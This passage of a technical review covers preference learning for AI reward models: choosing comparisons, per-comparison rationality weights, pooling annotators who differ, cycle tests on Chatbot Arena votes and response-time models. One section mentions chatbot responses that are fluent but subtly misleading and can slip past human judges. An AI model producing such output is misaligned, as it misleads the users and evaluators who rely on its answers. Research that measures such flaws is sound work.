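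Shen and colleagues compared these two methods with six others, including BatchBALD, which uses mutual information, and a rule that picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap. They also tried a version of D-optimality that counts the information in earlier answers. The experiments used responses from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and prompts from two datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from up to 22,500 possible ones, based on 500 random prompts. An existing reward model supplied the answers, and the researchers then retrained their own.

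In the test, each trained model ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 new prompts. The models were scored on how closely their rankings matched the existing reward model's and on how good their top responses were. The two D-optimal methods did best on both datasets and varied least between runs. They also did better with small batches and frequent retraining. A model supplied the preference answers, so these results don't show how well the methods work when people make mistakes.

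The method also takes p from a model trained with β = 1. Setting β to 1 is correct if the scores have accurately absorbed the annotators' β. But if overfitting has tripled every gap, a pair with a true score gap of 2 appears to have a gap of 6, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 to 0.0025. The learner would then avoid a useful comparison because p was too close to 1.

Shen and colleagues also let the learner compare responses to different prompts, which made every method more efficient and helped entropy sampling most. These comparisons can determine the constant that same-prompt comparisons leave open for each prompt. Sun and colleagues add that annotators make fewer mistakes on cross-prompt comparisons, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value. They calculate that annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly when β times the standard deviation of the rewards for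 a single prompt is 1. But their formula gives about 72.5%, because the difference between two rewards has twice the variance of either one. Both figures are well below the 92% accuracy at which answers are most informative about the size of a gap, so wider gaps should help.

Jayasinghe and colleagues found that entropy sampling did well in their setting. They simulated 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and tested six ways of choosing pairs, running each combination 50 times. Their Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability distribution over each item's score, which let them estimate how much the next answer would change the ranking, reduce uncertainty about it, or separate the items' scores.

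At low and moderate noise, entropy sampling gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise level, equivalent to the lowest β, the rule that tries to separate the scores was more accurate. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that entropy sampling then selects for uncertainty that comes from the judges' noise. Bıyık and colleagues found the same flaw in volume removal. Entropy sampling still gave the better estimate of how uncertain each item's rank was.

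The difference from the language-model results is probably due to the number of items. Each of the 25 essays has its own score, and the close pairs are most of what is left to settle. A reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so its comparisons must also cover a wide range of features.

Choosing only the most useful pairs can leave some pairs out entirely. With 15 items and 30 comparisons per item, entropy sampling used only 49% of the possible pairs. Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof that the ranking converges requires every pair to recur. Making 20% of the choices at random raised coverage to 72% and did little harm to accuracy.

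### A separate β for every comparison

No fixed β can correct a biased majority. If three out of four annotators prefer a biased answer, that answer gets the higher best-fitting score for any β. Changing β only changes the gap between the scores, which is 1.1 when β = 1 and 11 when β = 0.1.

The method that Horter and colleagues developed gives each comparison its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

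Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. β equals one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so an answer with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. If the three biased answers above have D = 0.5 and the correct one has D = 0.3, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by 2.6.

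D must describe the choice and not just the question, because if every answer to a question gets the same β, the biased majority still outweighs the other answers. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues tried lowering β for every answer to a question that invites bias. The trained chatbot answered 9.4% of test questions correctly, about the same as with a fixed β. Judging only the chosen response raised this to 54.6%.

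The results in the previous section were for three biased answers to each correct one. With equal numbers of each, the method raised accuracy from 47.9% to 82.7%. With five biased answers to each correct one, it raised accuracy from 1.8% to 53.5%. The method also worked with a second language model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. Scores on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

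For each of the 29 kinds of bias, the researchers used 20 labeled examples to check whether the judge tended to get the direction wrong, and reversed its scores if it did. They also added random errors to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. By their measure, the adjustments to β still did more good than harm, but they compared only the β values and did not train new chatbots with the noisier judge.

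Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which human answers to discount. They reply that the method applies only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. Their test questions also have correct answers, so they could check the model's judgments. Most questions about chatbot responses, such as which of two replies is kinder, have no answer key. If the model misclassified an unusual taste as a bias, it would set β near zero, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

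### When the annotator is a model

Many of the preference answers in this research no longer come from people. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model labels responses for qualities such as safety, and people provide only written guidelines. Shen and colleagues used a reward model as the annotator, and Horter and colleagues built their labels from questions with known answers.

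A model that always gives the same answer to the same question is an errorless teacher, so its answers to a single pair don't reveal the size of the gap in value. But a model can also provide a probability for its answer. Horter and colleagues calculate one from the scores their judge gives to the two possible replies, and they show it each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first position. A person would have to answer the same question about a thousand times to show that they prefer one response 95% of the time, give or take a percentage point or so, while a model can give such a figure almost at once. A developer could put that figure into the inverted choice rule and get a gap directly, but the gap would be meaningful only if the model's confidence rises with the difference in value as the rule assumes.

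## One reward model for many people: pooling teachers who differ

A developer who hires a thousand annotators usually pools their answers and fits one reward model, as though a single person had given them all. Annotators who want the same things can still answer differently if they differ in β, because some are more careful or know more. Annotators may also answer differently because they want different things. Freedman and colleagues model only differences in β and leave differences in values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

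Pooled answers to one query can't show which kind of difference is present. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, or that half the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. Repeating the query later with the same people would separate the two cases, because people who guess would repeat their first answer half the time, while people with firm preferences would almost always repeat it.

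### Same rewards, different β

Suppose two teachers have the same hidden rewards, but one has β = 0.5 and the other β = 5. Each answers half the queries. The table shows each teacher's chance of picking the better outcome.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 5 | Average | Single β that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 99.3% | 80.8% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 99.995% | 86.6% | 0.93 |
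| 4 | 88.1% | nearly 100% | 94.0% | 0.69 |

The matching β depends on the size of the gap. For very small gaps, it is the average of the two teachers' values, 2.75. For very large gaps, only the noisy teacher still makes mistakes, so the matching β falls toward 0.5.

Changing the rewards doesn't help either. For three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 points, the pooled odds of choosing the better outcome are 4.2 to 1 for each one-point step. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds across both steps should be the product of the odds for each step, which is 17.7 to 1. The pooled answers give 6.4 to 1, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs.

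Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Boltzmann-rational teacher can't always reproduce a mixture of such teachers. Their proof uses the same property of chains. In their example, one person values three responses at 1, 2 and 3, another values them at 1, 2 and 4, and the mismatch is only a few percent. The mismatch above is much larger because the two values of β are so far apart.

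If both teachers see the same mix of pairs, pooling still ranks the outcomes correctly, because a wider gap in value always raises the teachers' average accuracy, but it distorts the sizes of the gaps. For outcomes worth 0, 4 and 5 points, the lower gap is four times the upper one, but the best-fitting scores make it only 1.9 times as large. A learner using those scores would give up a certain 4 points for a 70% chance of 5 and a 30% chance of 0, which is worth 3.5 points on average.

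A developer can avoid this by recording who gave each answer and using that teacher's β in the choice rule. The record also makes the answers more informative. At a gap of 1 point, the Fisher information averages 0.112 per answer with names. Without names it is 0.037, even if the learner knows both values of β, so recording names adds about as much information as tripling the number of answers.

### Experts in different fields

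*The Expertise Problem* makes β depend on the query as well as the teacher. This can put outcomes in the wrong order even when everyone shares the same rewards.

Suppose an application paper is worth 3 points, a good theory paper 2 and a weak theory paper 0. A theorist compares the two theory papers with β = 5, but compares either of them with the application paper with β = 0.1. The theorist picks the application paper over the good theory paper 52% of the time and over the weak one 57% of the time, but almost always picks the good theory paper over the weak one. If all pairs come up equally often, the good theory paper wins 74% of its comparisons and the application paper wins 55%. The best-fitting scores make each paper's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so the good theory paper gets the highest score.

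Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each with a high β for one kind of movement and a lower β for others. A program called PEBBLE used the teachers' answers to learn two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. The table gives the average final reward over five runs.

| Teacher | Pairs of movements | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Those the reward model is unsure about | 396 | 259 |
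| Highest β for the query | Those the reward model is unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| Highest β for the query | Similar movements | 580 | 950 |
| Highest β for the query | A combination of both rules | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the best-qualified teacher clearly helped with walking. The evidence for the pole task is weaker, because the standard deviations for the first two rows were above 330. The researchers tried pairing similar movements because a pair that spans two fields may have no qualified teacher, but using only similar pairs may have hurt results on the pole task by producing uninformative questions.

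The program was given every teacher's β for every query, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge wouldn't be possible with real people. They suggest inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers to similar queries vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates rewards and rationality together, but shows that the fitting problem is not always convex in the two together, so a standard search may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

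### What one score adds up when people want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The few low-income users need this information badly. If the company pools all users' answers, the chatbot learns not to mention the grants.

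Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single fitted score ranks outcomes by Borda count, a voting rule that here means an outcome's average chance of beating another outcome. If people never err, this is the same as converting each person's rewards to percentile ranks and averaging them. Moving down one place in a person's ranking therefore counts the same whether that person barely notices or suffers greatly. They point out that giving extreme preferences less weight is sometimes desirable, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

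If people make Boltzmann errors, the strength of their preferences affects the count, more so when β is low. An example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally common types of people, A and B, and three responses.

| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward | Win rate, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
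| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

Response 2 has the highest average reward, but the pooled answers put it first only when people are noisier. When βΔ is small, the choice rule is approximately

P = ½ + βΔ/4

which is a straight line. Averaging it over people with the same β gives the average gap, so the pooled ranking matches the average reward. At high β the curve flattens, and a very strong preference wins hardly more often than a fairly strong one.

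The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer includes in comparisons. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 survey questions by the Pew Research Center. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

### What anonymous answers can't reveal

Another example from Shirali and colleagues shows why better statistics can't recover the average from pooled answers. Nine people in ten prefer response 2 to response 1 by half a point. The tenth finds response 2 offensive and rates it 10.5 points lower than response 1. Response 1 is better by 0.6 points on average, but response 2 wins 56% of comparisons. Response 2 would also win 56% of the time if everyone preferred it by about a quarter of a point. The pooled answers look the same in both populations, but response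 1 is better on average in the first and response 2 is better in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people answer without error, no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous answers. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous choice curve, including the Boltzmann rule, and proposed three remedies that use information about who answered.

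The simplest remedy is to record two answers from the same person. If people contradict one another but not themselves, their rewards must differ, and the learner can estimate the variance of the gap across people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the training loss for DPO, but their estimate relies on an approximation that fails when people differ greatly. In the example of the offensive response, the true variance is 10.9, but the estimate is 0.67 even if the learner knows the average gap.

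Another remedy is to have one person of every type answer each query, and keep only unanimous answers. Suppose one type prefers the first response by 1 point and another prefers the second by 3. Given that they agree, the odds that both choose the first are e¹ × e⁻³ = e⁻². The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is −1, the average gap.

The same method corrects the scores for the mixture of β = 0.5 and β = 5 teachers. For gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points, unanimous answers give scores of 2.75, 5.5 and 11, in the right proportions. But the method discards a lot of data. If ten types are each evenly split on a query, they all agree only once in 512 attempts on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains a chatbot directly and finds the right policy must discard every disagreement.

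They tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using unanimous answers raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers asked the three types about each pair repeatedly until all three agreed, so each label required at least three answers, compared with one for the ordinary method.

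The third remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average their scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every answer but requires more training and storage, and the developer must know each annotator's type.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement in anonymous data. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores, much as Thurstone gave each specimen its own dispersion. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They scored each response near the bottom of its range, so that it had to do well by both standards. One version of this model scored the harmful response higher on 13% of prompts designed to trick chatbots, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the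 ordinary model. A wide range doesn't show whether people disagree or make mistakes, because the method treats both as hidden influences on the answer.

### Larger losses at higher β

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average reward a developer can lose by pooling. They assume that everyone has the same β and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Distortion is the highest achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person answers one query, no method can guarantee a distortion below

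(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited people. With more answers per person, the limit still applies to many standard voting rules. The table also gives the upper limit that Gölz and colleagues prove for choosing the response with the highest fitted score.

| β | Errors at the widest possible gap | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a single fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
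| 0.5 | 37.8% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

To see where the formula comes from, suppose β = 5 and about 2.5% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their answers only 39 times as far from 50–50. The majority is also about 39 times as large, so the pooled votes split evenly on every pair of responses. The learner therefore can't identify the minority's favorite, even though its average value across everyone is 2.5 times that of any other response. At β = 0.5, the minority's answers would be 98 times as far from 50–50 as the majority's, so their favorite would get more than half the votes against any other response.

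The problem is still hard when people are noisy, however. At β = 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in average reward changes the win rate by only 0.025 percentage points, so the learner would need millions of answers to detect the difference.

The penalty that keeps a chatbot near its starting version can make the loss far worse. Suppose β = 10, and 4,999 of every 5,000 people value response A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The remaining person values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost every comparison involves C, which nearly always wins. B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 and A beats C about 2.2 times in 10,000, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting chatbot almost never produces C, the penalty prevents it from learning to. Training then steers it toward B, which is worth 1/500 as much as A on average.

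Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that DPO has the same problem. Their proof requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the chatbot normally produces. They don't know whether the loss can grow as fast when the compared responses match the chatbot's usual ones. They also show that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the lowest distortion in the table. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in the pooled votes.

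### Putting people on one scale

Averaging separate reward models requires a common unit. Without one, someone with β = 5 gets ten times the weight of someone with β = 0.5. If everyone has the same rewards, the learner can correct this by comparing their answers to one query, as in the hidden utility bandit. If their values differ, the reward gap between the options in that query differs too, so the developer needs a query with a known gap. The made-up rewards that Ghosal and colleagues showed people can provide one.

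Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, use money. They consider a grid operator that pays households to cut their energy use and wants to minimize the total cost to them, including discomfort. A household's reward is its payment minus its cost. The operator offers the same cut with two different payments, so the cost cancels out:

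P(larger payment) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payment))

Suppose two households each keep their heating on 88% of the time when offered no payment to cut it, so β times the cost of the cut is 2 for both. When choosing between two payments for the same cut, one $1 higher than the other, the first household picks the higher payment 88% of the time and the second picks it 62% of the time. Their β values are therefore 2 and 0.5 per dollar, so the cut costs the first household $1 and the second $4.

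In practice, almost everyone would take the extra dollar, just as almost nobody would choose $10 over $11 in the earlier example. Both β values would then look very high and both costs very low. Landolt and colleagues note that other pairs also work in principle. The operator could raise the payment for a cut until the household accepts half the time. That payment equals the household's cost regardless of its β, and the operator can work out β from how quickly acceptance rises around that payment.

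People may also lie to increase their payments. Landolt and colleagues therefore pay each household according to how much its participation lowers the others' total cost. In a simulation with 1,000 queries per household, a household gained at most $0.03 by misreporting its costs, compared with up to $0.22 if the operator instead paid each household its estimated cost.

Money is an imperfect unit for welfare, because a poor household may accept $1 for discomfort that a rich one wouldn't accept for $4. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range avoids this, but gives someone who barely cares the same influence as someone with a lot at stake. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only way of combining rewards that doesn't depend on the unknown constant added to each person's scores. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person does depend on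 it, because adding 100 points to one person's scores could change who is worst off. But the proof assumes that each person's scale is known. If β is unknown too, the weighted average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### When disagreement looks like noise

A learner that assumes everyone shares the same rewards has to treat disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, assumes a single true preference behind conflicting answers, and infers that preference while estimating each annotator's reliability. The objection to assuming shared rewards is that people with minority views then look unreliable and lose influence.

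Suppose nine annotators consistently prefer blunt replies and a tenth consistently prefers gentle ones. A model with one shared reward gives the tenth annotator a β of 0 and ignores their answers. The 2026 method describes each annotator more flexibly, with a table of how often they give each answer for each possible true preference. This model may treat the tenth annotator as reliably saying the opposite of the truth and count their vote for a gentle reply as evidence for the blunt one, which is worse than ignoring them.

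Modeling each person's answers separately addresses much of this objection. The tenth annotator gets their own rewards, and β measures how well their answers fit those rewards instead of the majority's. If they choose the gentle reply in nine out of ten repeated queries, random guessing is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. But someone whose answers do look random may be careless or may not mind which reply they get, and the learner can't tell which unless the rewards have a known unit.

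Separate models also need far more data per person. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) warns that estimates for small minority groups can be very inaccurate. Its method learns features that all groups share but lets each group weigh them differently. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's rewards from a few of their answers. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts the scores for each annotator but pulls the adjustments toward the group's when data are scarce. Methods like this reduce random error but also make a person with unusual views and few recorded answers look more like the majority.

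Even with an accurate model of every annotator, the developer must decide how to use these models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a pooled model acts as a hidden rule for combining people's welfare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks whether the goal should be an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that protects against bad outcomes. If the chatbot can adapt to each user, the tenth annotator can get gentle replies and the others blunt ones. If everyone must get the same reply, the gentle reply has the higher average reward only if the tenth annotator's preference is more than nine times as strong as the average preference of the others.

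## Chatbot Arena votes: close calls and differences that go unnoticed

When annotators guess, their answers split about evenly, and a reward model gives both responses about the same score. But they may be guessing because the responses are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Xing argues that hidden differences matter more for AI safety because harmful flaws are often subtle, as when a response is fluent but slightly misleading.

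### A separate β for every question

Xing's model gives each question its own β and adds a default, η:

ln(odds of choosing i over j) = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the reward gap the person would see after considering everything relevant, and β is the attention they give to this comparison. The default is a tendency, unrelated to the gap, to favor one option, such as whichever response comes first.

The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out which option is better. Suppose a person maximizes their expected payoff minus κ times the mutual information between the evidence and their choice. The log odds of their choice then equal a default value plus the gap divided by κ, so β = 1/κ. β is high for a false date that takes seconds to check and low for a flaw deep in a long proof. Xing treats the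 theory as motivation for the model, since the theory implies the formula only under extra conditions.

In this model, an even split has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Gap | β | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody notices the difference | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People notice it, but a habit cancels it out | 6 | 0.5 | −3 | 0 |

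### When no single score fits

If β is the same for every question and there are no defaults, scores equal to β times the hidden rewards fit the answers perfectly. Multiplying by β is the harmless rescaling from the first section.

Some defaults also fit perfectly but do harm. Suppose β = 0.5 and response A is 2 points better than response B, but people like B's format enough to add 1.5 to its log odds of winning. B then wins 62% of the time. A reward model can fit these votes by including the format's effect in B's score, and we can't detect this from the preference answers.

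When β varies between questions, there may be no scores that fit. Differences between scores cancel around any closed loop, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0, so for scores to fit, the log odds must also add up to zero around every loop. Xing proves that this cycle test is also sufficient. If every loop sums to zero, a learner can set one item's score to 0 and find the others by adding log odds along any path, since all paths give the same result.

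In Xing's three-item example, A is worth 2 points, B 1 and C 0. The number ε is small and equals 0.4 in the last column.

| Pair | Reward gap | β | Log odds | How often the better item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 59.9% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 59.9% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88.1% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores fits. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway gets the nearest set of scores. For small ε and equally common pairs, this is the least-squares solution. With C's score set to 0 and A and B scoring x and y, it minimizes

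(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so

x = (8/3)ε and y = (10/3)ε

The fitted model ranks B above A. At ε = 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the reversal doesn't depend on the approximation. It happens because people easily notice that B is better than C. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B gets the higher score, as the good theory paper did in the previous section.

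More answers in the same proportions would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking. When ε is small and the two pairs that include C are equally common, the model ranks A first only if more than half the questions compare A with B directly.

### What answers alone can't separate

A learner can't solve this problem by adding β and the default to its model, because any rewards would then fit any answers. Xing proves this by choosing any rewards and any values of β, then setting each default to the observed log odds minus β times the reward gap.

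For example, if people choose B over C 88% of the time, the log odds are 2. If β is 1, this could mean either that B is 2 points better, or that C is 1 point better and people have a default of 3 toward B.

Ruling out defaults helps only a little. The learner can still set each β to the log odds divided by the gap, so any rewards in the same order as the majorities fit equally well. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the answers as well as 100, 1 and 0. Noisy answers normally reveal the sizes of the gaps, but if β can take any value on each question, they reveal only the order, as errorless answers do.

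A larger network or more data doesn't change this. The learner needs some outside information about how β and the defaults vary.

### How many answers a low β requires

Even with β known and no default, inattention is expensive. Suppose the gap is either +δ or −δ, and the learner wants to be wrong about the sign with probability at most α. Each correct answer adds βδ to the log odds in favor of the truth, and each wrong one subtracts βδ. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the average gain is

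D = (2p − 1) × βδ = βδ × tanh(βδ/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds its argument when that is positive. D is therefore at most β²δ²/2.

To meet the error limit, the learner needs the probabilities of the possible sets of n answers to differ enough between the two cases. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, must be at least 1 − 2α. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(nD/2). Combining the two limits gives

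n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / D ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

The table compares the minimum for 95% reliability with the number of answers that a simple majority vote needs.

| βδ | Minimum for any method | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 14 | about 45 |
| 0.1 | 325 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |

The bound is loose by a factor of about three, but it grows at the right rate. When β is small, cutting it to a tenth multiplies the number of answers needed by 100, and when β is zero, no number of answers is enough.

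Xing also points out that choosing questions well can't make up for judges' inattention. Entropy sampling, which can treat noise in their answers as useful uncertainty, would even favor the questions they ignore.

### Looking for cycles in the votes

The effect of attention should be detectable in public votes, because a β that varies between pairs generally produces loops that don't sum to zero. Xing looked for such loops in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks the chatbots by Bradley–Terry scores.

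The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group. This left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent loops to test.

The best-fitting scores explain most of the variation in the log odds, and the rest is the cyclic part. Xing measures the cyclic part's share of the sum of squared log odds, weighting each pair by its number of votes. This share is 31% in the example with A, B and C, and 4.2% in the Arena votes.

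Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and matched or exceeded the real one in fewer than 1% of simulations (p = 0.008). The result held with minimums of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

The misfit is small, however. The best single set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, about as much as predicting 50% for an event whose true probability is 53.4%. Correcting for sampling noise reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits.

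Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a cyclic part makes majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, only when it outweighs the part that scores can explain.

The test can't show that attention caused the cycles. Xing notes that pooling votes across people and prompts could also produce them. The pooled answers of the β = 0.5 and β = 5 teachers in the previous section are an example.

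Splitting the votes by topic only weakly supports the attention explanation. The cyclic share was 8.1% on coding prompts, against 4.5% expected from noise (p = 0.088), and 4.1% on creative prompts, against 2.9% expected. Xing considers this pattern expected because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical prompts showed no excess, and errors in mathematics can also be hard to spot.

### Near-copies get clearer verdicts

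*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the attention explanation more directly, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. The researchers avoided the identification problem by grouping pairs of chatbots before looking at the votes. Some pairs were versions of one model, some were different sizes from one generation, and others shared only a developer. They then estimated how β in each group compares with β for unrelated chatbots.

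If a low β reflects differences that are hard to notice, near-copies should have the lowest β. They had the highest.

| Relationship | Relative β, ties dropped | Relative β, ties as half wins | Relative β in newer votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Same developer | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other chatbots implied a win rate of 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the features two near-copies share cancel out, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Unrelated chatbots differ in many ways, and choosing between them is more a matter of taste. In the newer votes, the similarity in wording between two chatbots' responses predicted β so well that knowing their family relationship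 added little.

Dropping ties could hide some inattention, because a voter who notices no difference may call a tie. Versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated chatbots. But β was still higher for related chatbots than for unrelated ones when ties counted as half wins. Attention therefore doesn't explain the main pattern in these votes, though voters may still miss flaws in particular responses.

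Pooling across prompts probably explains some of the departure from a single score. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge responses to 200 prompts and tested the effect of adding a near-copy to the options. Pitis's example of ten paraphrases implies that a near-copy should take votes mainly from its twin. With all prompts pooled, adding a near-copy raised the log odds of choosing an outside option over the twin by 0.10. Within individual prompts, the increase was only 0.03 and could have been zero. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, which alone can create an apparent effect in pooled data.

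Correcting for family relationships between chatbots hardly changed the Arena ranking, and no two related chatbots swapped places. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated chatbots, so ignoring these relationships mainly causes errors in predicting how often a new version will beat the old one. A developer can avoid these errors by having voters compare the two versions directly. In simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to measure the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

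### What response times can and can't separate

Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer, and tests the idea on data from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the two options is known, which is almost never the case for preferences.

The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits. The difference is this large partly because either bar could be the better one. If the learner's data had identified the better bar, mistakes would have provided some information about the size of the gap.

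People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, nearly as much as one step in the true gap. Xing compares this to the model's default, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Most research on response times uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary a in favor of one option or −a in favor of the other. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap. The model implies

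P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔ))

average thinking time = a × tanh(aΔ) / Δ

The first line is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a, so β here measures caution. A person with a high boundary waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. A learner can infer the product aΔ from the choices. Dividing the average choice (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) by the average time gives the ratio Δ/a. The learner can then work out the gap Δ and the boundary a from the product and the ratio.

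The table shows the limits of what this can settle. The last row adds inattention by letting the evidence drift as if the gap were only a quarter of its true size.

| Person | True gap | Gap they notice | Boundary | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, small gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Hurried, large gap | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Careful, overlooks most of a large gap | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

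Response times easily identify the hurried person, but they can't distinguish a small gap from a large one that a careful person mostly overlooks, because the person receives the same evidence in both cases. Xing says response times contain the information needed to tell a near-tie from a large gap that people failed to resolve. In this model, that is true only if people failed because they stopped too early. In the tilted-bar experiment, people answered faster when the gaps were larger because they could see the differences.

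### How much response times help

Response times are more clearly useful for measuring the gaps that people do notice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives how precise the estimates become if the drift-diffusion model holds. For a single pair, each answer's Fisher information about the gap is proportional to the average thinking time. The table applies this result to the teachers from the second section, with a gap of 1 point and a target standard error of 0.1.

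| β | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, with times | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,700 | about 1,630 | 0.06 |
| 1 | about 510 | about 430 | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | about 230 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | about 600 | 41 | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 20 | 5.0 |

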